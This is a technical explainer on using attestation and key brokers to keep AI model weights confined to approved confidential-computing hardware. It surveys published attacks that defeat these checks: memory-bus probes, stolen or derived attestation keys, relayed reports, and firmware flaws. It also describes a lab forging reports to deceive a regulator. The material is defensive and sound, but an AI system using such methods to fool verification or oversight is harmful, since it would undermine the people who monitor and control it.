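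The broker cannot observe whether network cards receive only ciphertext, or whether the VM refuses new devices later. It relies on the VM's software to enforce both rules, and on the measurement to identify that software. The owner therefore has to review the code that produces a measurement before approving that measurement.

### Three requests

Suppose every device passes. The broker receives one report from the VM and eight from the accelerators, finds eight different identities, and confirms that the nonce and transport key are correct. It then sends the encrypted weight key. The operator can copy this reply as it crosses the network but cannot decrypt it.

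If one of the eight accelerators returns a firmware measurement that does not match its reference value, the broker refuses the whole request. It does so even though the other seven pass, because the VM could send weights to any of the eight. No accelerator has received any weights yet, so there are none to erase.

The policy requires eight different identities, so leaving out the third accelerator's report or submitting the fourth's twice would not help. The operator has to repair or replace the third accelerator and make a new request with a new nonce.

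The model would fit on fewer than eight B200s, so an owner worried about downtime could approve a second policy for a VM with exactly seven accelerators, if the serving software can split the model across seven. The operator would then have to detach the faulty card from the VM, not just omit its report.

The last request includes an unexpected network card, which the VM's software lists as a legacy entry with no signed evidence. The card has no access to private memory, so the broker releases the key, logs the card and notifies the owner. Refusing would do little to stop a hostile operator, who would hide the card, because the host controls which devices the VM can see. It would mostly penalise honest operators who had forgotten to update their paperwork. The processor and the accelerators block even a hidden card from private memory.

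However, the broker refuses to release the key if the VM has given the new card access to its private memory, even if the card can attest. For example, a ConnectX-7 that matches the firmware hashes in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* is a genuine card with known firmware, but the owner has not agreed to let it read the weights.

If the card appears after the key is released, the broker is no longer involved, so the VM's software must deny the card access. Kostal and colleagues likewise assume the set of devices stays fixed once the VM is running and require the system to block changes such as plugging in a new GPU.

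### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026 as an open specification with software and tests. WCM is for model builders whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

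In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a manifest that identifies a set of weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the required platform evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The policy therefore stays with the weights, and a reviewer can see what both parties approved.

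The broker also stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance, which Siddique calls pinning. Without pinning, a customer could write a lenient policy, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request. The signatures would be valid even though the customer isn't authorized to approve the policy.

Key release resembles the seven steps above. The broker issues a single-use challenge, and the VM returns processor evidence, plus GPU evidence if the policy requires it. The broker then encrypts the model key to a transport key that the evidence covers.

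According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company mentions one H100 rather than a server with eight accelerators. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This makes it easier to confirm that the software matches its source code, but it doesn't test the hardware.

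The public tests cover much less. The suite has 91 checks in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They test manifest signatures, release decisions, custody while the model runs, and the records that link a modified model to its original. The processor evidence comes from synthetic certificate roots, created for the tests to stand in for the manufacturer's. The portable tests do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence, so a broker that could not check a real NVIDIA report could still pass all 91 checks.

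Siddique describes the result as a self-test of the reference software, not an independent certification. He also ran a small public example in which the broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused when the measurement changed. That example also used synthetic evidence and loaded no weights.

Such tests help find mistakes in the release rules, but an owner should also test the broker on the actual server. The owner should at least submit a genuine set of reports, a set with an altered accelerator report, and a set with an accelerator missing, and confirm that the broker refuses the last two.

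NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers includes a key broker that does much the same job. When a program needs a secret, the Attestation Agent software inside the confidential VM contacts the external broker and gathers evidence. NVIDIA developed the architecture with the Confidential Containers project, whose verification software is called Trustee.

| | Weight Custody Manifest | Broker in NVIDIA's architecture |
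|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Control the release of model weights | Release any secret that a container needs |
| Release policy | In a manifest that the builder and custodian sign | Set by whoever runs the verifier and the broker |
| After release | The VM must renew its authorisation or stop and wipe the key | NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup |
| Maturity | A developer preview, before version 1.0 | A reference design that uses existing open-source components |

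The designs differ mainly in who can change the policy. In NVIDIA's design, an owner who runs the broker keeps control of the policy. If a customer or cloud provider runs it, the owner needs other assurance that nobody has relaxed the policy, which WCM's joint signatures are meant to provide. But a dishonest custodian who already holds the model key could ignore the manifest and release the key anyway. In either design, the owner should therefore run the broker or verify it through attestation.

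### Checks after release

A successful key release shows that the server was acceptable at that moment. The owner can repeat the check, but has to choose how often to do so and what happens if it fails.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats it about every 72 minutes. Manifold Labs runs the system, and engineers from Intel co-wrote the paper. Anonymous hardware owners supply the servers, so Manifold Labs treats every operator as potentially hostile.

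Each server receives an encrypted disk for its confidential VM. At startup, a small program sends the VM's measurements to a key broker, which releases the disk key only if they match the expected values. This check covers the processor and the boot software. The next check includes the GPUs' evidence, and the server must pass it before receiving any customer's work. An owner who put model weights on the startup disk would therefore release them before the GPUs had been checked.

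In each later check, a validator (a computer that monitors the servers) sends a nonce. The VM collects a report on its GPUs and puts it into the processor's signed report. The broker sends the signed report to Intel's verification service, then checks the measurements and the GPU evidence. If anything fails, the system marks the server as offline and moves its work elsewhere.

The broker also ties each VM to the internet address from which it first attested. As Patidar and colleagues argue, this makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk to another machine, but an operator who controls the network can give the same address to different hardware.

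A server that goes bad just after a check can operate for up to 72 minutes before the next one. How much an attacker can steal in that time depends on the outgoing connection. For the 700 GB model:

| Outgoing connection | Data sent in 72 minutes | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | The whole model, after 14 seconds | 100% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 540 GB | 77% |
| 1 megabit per second | 0.54 GB | 0.08% |

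On the fastest connection, even a check every minute would be too late to stop a thief from copying the model. Frequent checks are much more useful on a server with a strict limit on outgoing data, because copying the model then takes many check intervals.

Repeated checks also miss some attacks. The measurements in Patidar and colleagues' system cover the software that the VM loaded at startup. If an attacker exploits a bug in that software while it runs, the startup measurements stay the same and the next check passes. Repeated checks are better at detecting a GPU that has left confidential mode, a certificate that the manufacturer has revoked, or firmware that the owner no longer accepts.

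Taking a server offline does not erase what it already holds. WCM also requires the VM to stop serving the model and wipe the key if it fails to renew in time. This depends on the VM's software and on a clock the host cannot slow down. Siddique warns that a change of state in the reference software does not prove that a real system has erased its memory. The VM must also clear the decrypted weights from its memory and from the accelerators, since the model can keep running without the key.

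After a reset, an accelerator has to attest again, but the VM may still have the weight key and could reload the weights onto the accelerator without contacting the broker. The owner's software should therefore treat any reset as ending the approval and request a new one for the whole set of devices.

A newly discovered flaw can suddenly make accepted firmware unacceptable. For example, AMD released updates for CVE-2025-54510, a flaw that let researchers at ETH Zurich forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The owner then removes the old firmware from the accepted list, and affected servers fail their next renewal.

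Immediate removal could shut down every server at once, so an owner may prefer to allow a few days for updates. A delay is reasonable for a minor flaw but makes little sense for one that allows forged reports, because the broker can no longer rely on anything an unpatched server reports, including its firmware version.

Only the broker and the VM enforce a key's expiry date, so anyone who has copied both the key and the encrypted file can still decrypt the file years later. Revocation stops future releases but cannot recall weights already copied in plaintext. After a suspected leak, a new key protects the next version of the model but not the old one.

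### Auditing the releases

The broker's log is the main record of which servers received the key. For each request, it should include the time, nonce, evidence, verifier's result, policy version, decision and reason for the decision. It should identify the weight file and its key but never contain the key itself. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, an auditor who regularly receives the latest hash can detect later changes or deletions.

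An outside auditor who has the original evidence can repeat the verifier's work and confirm that each release followed the policy. Kostal and colleagues' format has an optional field for this evidence and another for the policies the verifier applied. The broker should also save the manufacturer's responses about certificate revocation, because a certificate that was valid at the time of release may be revoked later.

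The auditor may also want to know which code made the decision. In TrustMee, the signed result includes a hash of the plug-in that checked the evidence. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that a recipient otherwise has to trust whatever plug-ins the verifier's operator has installed.

A log of key releases does not show what the software did with the weights afterwards. OPAQUE (2026) has proposed a format called TRACE for recording which software ran, which policies applied and which tools an AI agent used. TRACE could make records from different cloud providers easier to compare, but each record includes only what the software writing it captures.

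Auditors therefore need to read the serving software as well. Siddique points out that approving software does not remove any function it has for exporting weights. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish the full software behind its Model Vault so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. They can then use the measurement to confirm that a server is running the version they reviewed.

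The hardest thing to audit is whether the log is complete. A lab that owns the weights can give the key to a server without using the broker, or run a second broker with no log. A customer or insurer may accept that risk because the lab has a strong incentive to protect its own model. A regulator investigating the lab cannot accept it, and would need control over both the broker and how the lab creates and stores the key.

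Detailed logs also give away information. The evidence in Kostal and colleagues' sample includes an identifier unique to the physical machine, the VM's identifier, the operating system and its version, and the security advisories that apply to the processor. An attacker could use the advisories to find vulnerable servers. From the number and timing of requests alone, a competitor could work out how many accelerators a lab is using and when it launches a new model. Matching measurements also suggest that two servers are running the same software.

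The owner can limit the exposure by keeping the original evidence in encrypted storage and giving most auditors only the decisions, the policy versions and a random label for each machine. If the log contains a hash of the evidence, the owner can later show an auditor the evidence for a few disputed releases, and the auditor can check it against the hash to confirm nobody has replaced it.

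## When valid reports give a false answer

A key broker can confirm that a report has a valid signature, includes the right nonce and matches the owner's policy. It cannot confirm that the signing key is still inside its chip, that the chip is in the machine the owner has in mind, or that the approved firmware and software do what the owner expects. An attacker needs a different kind of access to exploit each gap.

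| Failure | Access the attacker needs | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen attestation key | Physical access to any one machine of the right type or, for some AMD processors, control of the host's software and firmware | A confidential VM is protecting the weights |
| Relayed evidence | Control of the machine under inspection and a connection to a genuine one | The report describes the machine under inspection |
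| Flawed firmware that the policy accepts | Control of the host's software | The processor enforces its access rules |
| Compromised manufacturer | The manufacturer's signing keys or its cooperation | The device and its firmware are genuine |
| Approved software that exports weights | Influence over the software or its settings, or a bug to exploit | The weights stay on the approved devices |

### Patterns in encrypted memory

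Memory encryption is supposed to make the contents of memory modules useless to anyone without the key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that the encrypted data alone can reveal a lot. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected regions such as confidential VMs.) They built a probe that records the traffic between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. Its second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

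The attack works because server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. They encrypt each block using a key and the block's address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer sees only two ciphertexts and, after learning what one of them means, can read every later answer. Signing software can leak its secret key in a similar way, because it looks up values in a small table in an order that depends on that key, and the repeated ciphertexts reveal the order.

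Encryption that produced a different result on every write would prevent this. Intel's older SGX technology, which protects a single program rather than a whole VM, used such encryption on PCs. Intel dropped this protection from server processors as it raised the amount of memory they could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption in existing processors, so a full fix requires new hardware.

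| Target | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| Fifth-generation Intel Xeon with SGX and TDX | Extracted the key that certifies the machine's reports, while Intel's status for the machine was "UpToDate" |
| AMD Zen 5 EPYC with SEV-SNP | Extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential VM |
| Secret Network, a blockchain system that uses SGX | Extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key for the network |
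| dstack, a toolkit for running programs under TDX | Passed Intel and NVIDIA attestation while running programs with no protection |

The Intel result is the most damaging because the stolen key can sign reports. AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate secure processor, and the researchers do not claim to have taken it. They took keys belonging to software in the VM, and such keys may be enough to steal weights. An attacker who extracted the private transport key that a VM uses to receive the weight key could decrypt the broker's reply and then the weight file.

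Weights are harder to attack than keys because blocks of weights rarely repeat, but they may still be at risk while a processor computes with them. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext. On the example server, the accelerators do the computing, and their memory is much harder to tap.

Neither manufacturer plans to treat the probe as a flaw in its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Both companies had published this limit beforehand, but an owner who reads only the attestation result could easily assume that it covers attacks by a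 hostile technician.

Intel offers some protection against Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025, in which a device on the memory connection makes several addresses lead to the same stored data. Intel recommends a mode that adds a cryptographic check to the contents of memory, available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores. This check should expose altered or redirected data, but it is unlikely to stop the TEE.fail probe, which only reads the data passing over the connection.

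### What a stolen key can sign

A thief with the Intel key can sign a report for any software running on any computer. A nonce does not help, because the thief can include it in the forged report. The theft can also affect owners who have never dealt with the opened machine. A thief could buy a single server, take its key at leisure and use it to request those owners' weights.

The stolen key also undermines trust in accelerators, even though nobody has attacked them. Only the hash in the VM's own signed report links a GPU's report to that VM, so a thief who can forge the VM's report can include the hash of any GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues did much the same in their dstack test, presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. The language model front end they ran this way passed NVIDIA's attestation despite running outside any protection.

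On the example server, a broker could receive eight genuine accelerator reports and one forged VM report that together satisfy every rule in the owner's policy. The broker would then send the weight key to an ordinary computer. A design that sends the key to the accelerator itself would be safer, because the forged VM report would not give the thief the accelerator's private key. The accelerator would also have to block programs that copy the weights out.

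The forged report looks normal. The best clue is the processor's identifier, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to one chip. The broker might notice the same chip making requests from two cities, or find that the cloud provider has never owned it. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to named processors in places known to be secure, which would stop a thief whose key came from any other processor. Revoking the stolen key also works, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

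### Stealing a key without opening the machine

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how an attacker can use only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of a Milan processor, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its startup firmware, for example through the management controller.

AMD designed these keys to limit the damage from old, vulnerable firmware. The processor repeatedly hashes its root secret, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware, and derives the signing key from the result. Because hashing works in only one direction, someone who breaks into old firmware can work out the keys for even older versions but not for newer ones, and a verifier can safely reject the old versions.

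An attacker with the root secret can calculate the key for every firmware version. The attacker can then forge reports that list the latest release while the processor runs firmware from 2021, so a rule that requires recent firmware offers no protection against this attack.

Shen and Qin reported the second part of their attack to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on first exploiting a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. This is not very reassuring, because AMD had responded to that earlier vulnerability by saying that verifiers could detect old firmware through attestation, and the new attack defeats that check.

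The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan. The owner of valuable weights should exclude Milan processors from the policy, whatever firmware version they report. Later processors need separate study, since Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects the root secret.

### A genuine machine that answers for another

An attacker may not need to forge a report. Sardar (2026) describes an attacker who relays the verifier's nonce to a genuine machine and returns that machine's report. A host could do much the same with a GPU in another rack.

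The harm from a relayed report depends on what the verifier wants to know. If the broker encrypts the weight key to a transport key in the report, relaying the report gains the attacker little unless they can also get the matching private key. But an inspector who asks what a particular rack is doing would get a false answer, because the report describes a different rack.

The processor's identifier can expose a relay too. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel, AMD and Arm all provide an identifier unique to each processor, either in the report or in its accompanying certificate. An inspector who has recorded the identifier of the processor in the rack can reject a report from any other chip. A remote customer would have difficulty finding someone trustworthy to say which identifiers belong to which building.

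### Tying a VM to a data centre

Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of hardware, but not where the hardware is. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from the server's TPM. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so a valid TPM report shows that the provider recognises that machine as its own.

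In the stronger version of the design, for a dedicated server, the two kinds of evidence come together as follows:

1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the host's software and records the result in the physical TPM.
2. The host creates a virtual TPM for the confidential VM. The virtual TPM's signing key works only if the measurements in the physical TPM match the approved ones, and the physical TPM signs a statement that vouches for the key.
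3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own processor-signed report.
4. The verifier checks both reports, both certificate chains and the nonce. It also confirms that the two reports agree on the software that started in the VM.

The last check addresses the mix-and-match attack, in which an operator runs the VM on one machine and presents TPM evidence from another. The measurements alone would not identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. DCEA therefore uses the certificates to identify the machine and the links between the reports to show that the VM runs on it.

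Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on dedicated Google Cloud servers with TDX and formally proved that a hostile host cannot make the verifier accept evidence from two different machines. The proof assumes that the cloud provider does not tamper with its hardware, that the supply chain is honest and that an attacker cannot forge hardware signatures.

The assumption about signatures is a serious limitation after TEE.fail. Someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a VM report that names the virtual TPM of a genuine cloud server. To prevent this, the provider would also have to publish or sign its processors' identifiers, so that the verifier could reject anyone else's chip.

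In the simpler version, for ordinary rented VMs, the provider controls both the virtual TPM and its certificate. The researchers admit this is weaker but argue that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

Several other schemes also let someone vouch for a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
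| DCEA | The cloud provider | A certified TPM, linked to the VM | The prototype covers only Intel TDX |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The machine's owner | A signed statement about an identifier in the processor's certificate | Intel only, and does not check the hypervisor |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A certificate for the processor's identifier | Depends on the organisation's physical security |
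| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations jointly | A shared register of processors and locations | Requires costly checks, such as visits by members, and a majority vote |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD and a registered cloud provider | A signing key that AMD issues for that provider | AMD only, and intended for cloud providers |

POE is still in development, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) published a revised draft of its format in July. AMD's VLEK is less useful on Milan than it appears, because the key that protects the provider's key on its way to the chip is the same kind that Shen and Qin learned to derive.

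TEE Anchor is the lightest of these schemes. Sakurai's prototype added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of a TDX report, while DCEA takes about 550 milliseconds to get a report from a physical TPM, or 300 from a virtual one. DCEA also checks the hypervisor, which TEE Anchor doesn't, so the comparison is not quite fair. Sakurai ran the Arm part of the test in an emulator for lack of production hardware.

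*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) lists time limits among DCEA's defences, since a relay adds delay. But a round trip through optical fibre to a machine 1,000 kilometres away takes only about 10 milliseconds, which would be hard to notice in a step that takes half a second. Timing can therefore expose only a very long or slow detour.

They also note that, under all such schemes, a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building and it would continue to pass until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. Shorter expiry dates would reduce this risk but require more frequent stocktaking. The endorsements also cover processors and TPMs rather than accelerators, so the owner of the weights still needs a separate way to link them to the eight accelerators.

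### Flaws in firmware that the policy accepts

A report can be truthful and come from the right machine but describe firmware with an undisclosed flaw. Shen and Qin's survey includes two attacks from 2025 that are directly relevant to which devices can read the weights.

The first, RMPocalypse, let a hostile hypervisor influence the initial contents of AMD's Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each memory page. If the table is wrong, the processor could let a network card read private memory even though all the measurements match.

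The second, BadAML, exploited configuration tables that the host supplies when a VM starts. The VM's launch measurement did not cover these tables, and a hostile host could use them to run its own code inside the VM's operating system. The measurement would still match the approved software, so the verifier would not detect the extra code.

Both attacks require control of the host's software. Once the manufacturer publishes a fix, the owner can require the newer firmware, as with the flaws in PCI Express link encryption. For BadAML, the owner should also ask whether the VM measures or restricts everything the host gives it at startup.

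Until an attack is published, the owner does not know which versions the verifier should reject. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their Milan attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. Such delays are normal and give manufacturers time to prepare fixes. In the meantime, an owner can limit the damage with protections that do not depend on the processor, such as a cap on outgoing data.

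### A compromised manufacturer

Rezabek and colleagues assume, as is usual in the field, that the manufacturer's keys are safe. A manufacturer has several keys, and the consequences of a theft depend on which one the attacker gets.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Key that certifies devices | Make an imitation device, or a program on an ordinary computer, look like a genuine chip | An identifier missing from purchase records, or two different keys for the same identifier |
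| Key that signs firmware | Load altered firmware onto a genuine device | Measurements that match no published value, unless the altered firmware can falsify them |
| Key that signs reference values | Make altered firmware match an apparently official list | A list that differs from the one other customers received |

An attacker would have to break into the manufacturer's signing systems, bribe someone with access or have the legal power to compel the company. This is much harder than opening a server, but it could affect every device the company has sold.

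A faulty signature check can have the same effect as a stolen firmware key. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Shen and Qin write that the resulting attack, EntrySign, let an attacker load any microcode. AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers, and a verifier can require those versions.

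Someone who had stolen the certification key could get past a list of approved processor identifiers by issuing a certificate that combined an approved identifier with their own key. To detect this, the owner would have to record each device's public key at delivery and reject any other key. Keeping these records current would be tedious because, as Sakurai points out, processors' attestation keys change with each security update.

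Requiring evidence from two companies also helps. With DCEA, a thief who had only Intel's keys would still need a TPM report backed by the cloud provider's certificate. But the thief could try to use a report from a genuine server, so the verifier would also need a trustworthy record of which processor and TPM belong together.

### Approved software that sends the weights out

Even if every device is genuine and nobody has stolen a key, the approved software can still send the weights to the wrong place. Attestation can prove that a program ran on given data, but it can't provide confidence that the program does what its user wants, a distinction Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

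Suppose the serving software on the example server backs up the model to a storage address in a settings file that the VM's launch measurement does not cover. An administrator replaces the address with their own. The software reads the weights from private memory, encrypts them for the new recipient and sends them through one of the network cards.

The system still satisfies every rule in the owner's policy. The processors, accelerators and switches are genuine, the VM runs the approved software, and the network card handles only ciphertext. But the administrator has the key to it. A report from the network card can establish the card's model and firmware, but not who will be able to read the data it carries. Device attestation therefore does not establish which data can reach which recipient (information flow).

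An attacker could get the same result through a bug in the software or a malicious change to a code library it uses. Attestation does not catch either if the owner has approved the affected version. Sakurai treats bugs in the protected program as outside the scope of TEE Anchor.

The most likely sign of theft is an increase in outgoing traffic. If the server normally sends 10 GB of answers a day, copying the 700 GB model in one day would raise traffic to 71 times the usual level. Copying it over a year would add only about 1.9 GB a day, or 19 percent, which could be mistaken for growth in demand.

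The owner can make export harder by including the settings in the measurement and by building a fixed list of permitted recipients and their public keys into the approved software. Splitting the software into two programs also helps. One would hold the weights and have no network access, while the other would handle the network and receive only short pieces of text from the first. Reviewers could then concentrate on the narrow connection between them, although someone could still hide a little data in ordinary answers.

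### The cloud customer and the regulator

The same failure can be minor for one person relying on a report and decisive for another, depending on whom they distrust. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider may trust the provider's physical security but not every administrator with remote access. A regulator inspecting an AI lab may distrust the organisation that owns the hardware and controls the building.

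| Failure | Customer who trusts the site | Regulator who distrusts the hardware's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack on the server | A small risk, mainly from insiders | A central risk, because the owner can work on the server undisturbed |
| Key stolen from another machine | Serious, unless the provider vouches for each processor | Serious, because the owner can take a key from its own spare server |
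| Relayed evidence | Usually minor, if the weight key goes only to a transport key in the report | Serious, because it hides what the inspected machine is doing |
| Flawed firmware | Serious, because administrators control the host | Serious, because the owner may prefer to keep the flaw |
| Compromised manufacturer | Usually an acceptable risk | Serious if the owner or its government can influence the manufacturer |
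| Export by approved software | Serious for the customer's own weights | Serious, because weights could reach undeclared machines |

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think a contract with the provider and the provider's own evidence may be enough for the customer. Google, for example, signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud. Their view seems right for most businesses, but the customer is still exposed to insiders. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the TEE.fail attack at 15 minutes, so a brief lapse in supervision could be enough. A customer with very valuable weights should ask who may open the servers and whether those people ever work alone.

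A lab that owns both the weights and the server gains nothing by stealing its own model, but it might attack the server to forge reports and deceive a regulator. For example, it might claim that a machine runs an approved model under agreed restrictions when it runs something else. Proof of Cloud does not help if the lab itself signs the evidence about its machines. The economic argument behind Proof of Cloud is also weaker here, because a lab may have more to gain by deceiving a regulator than a cloud provider would by spying on a customer.

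If the lab rents its servers from an independent cloud provider, that provider's endorsement is worth more. But the lab may be one of the provider's largest customers, and the regulator would have to judge whether the provider would risk that business to report a violation.

A model owner who sends weights to a customer's own data centre also faces a hostile hardware owner. OPAQUE's manifest is meant for this situation, but a customer who extracts a processor's key could forge reports that satisfy it. On Hopper servers, the customer could also try to tap the unencrypted links between GPUs, an attack that NVIDIA considers out of scope, according to Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*.

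A regulator could therefore have its inspectors record processor identifiers on site in its own register, then protect the machines with physical seals. If the lab extracted a key before the inspectors applied the seals, it could go on forging reports from outside the sealed room, so the inspectors should have the machine's keys replaced after securing it. Sakurai mentions that Intel has a factory reset for this kind of purpose. Changing the firmware version would not help on a Milan processor whose root secret the lab already had, so the regulator should not accept that processor's reports as evidence.

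Cryptographic proofs could reduce the regulator's dependence on hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that a zero-knowledge proof can guarantee that a particular model produced an output, but slows the model by several orders of magnitude. A regulator might still be able to check a few answers this way, but the proofs would not reveal which devices hold a copy of the weights.
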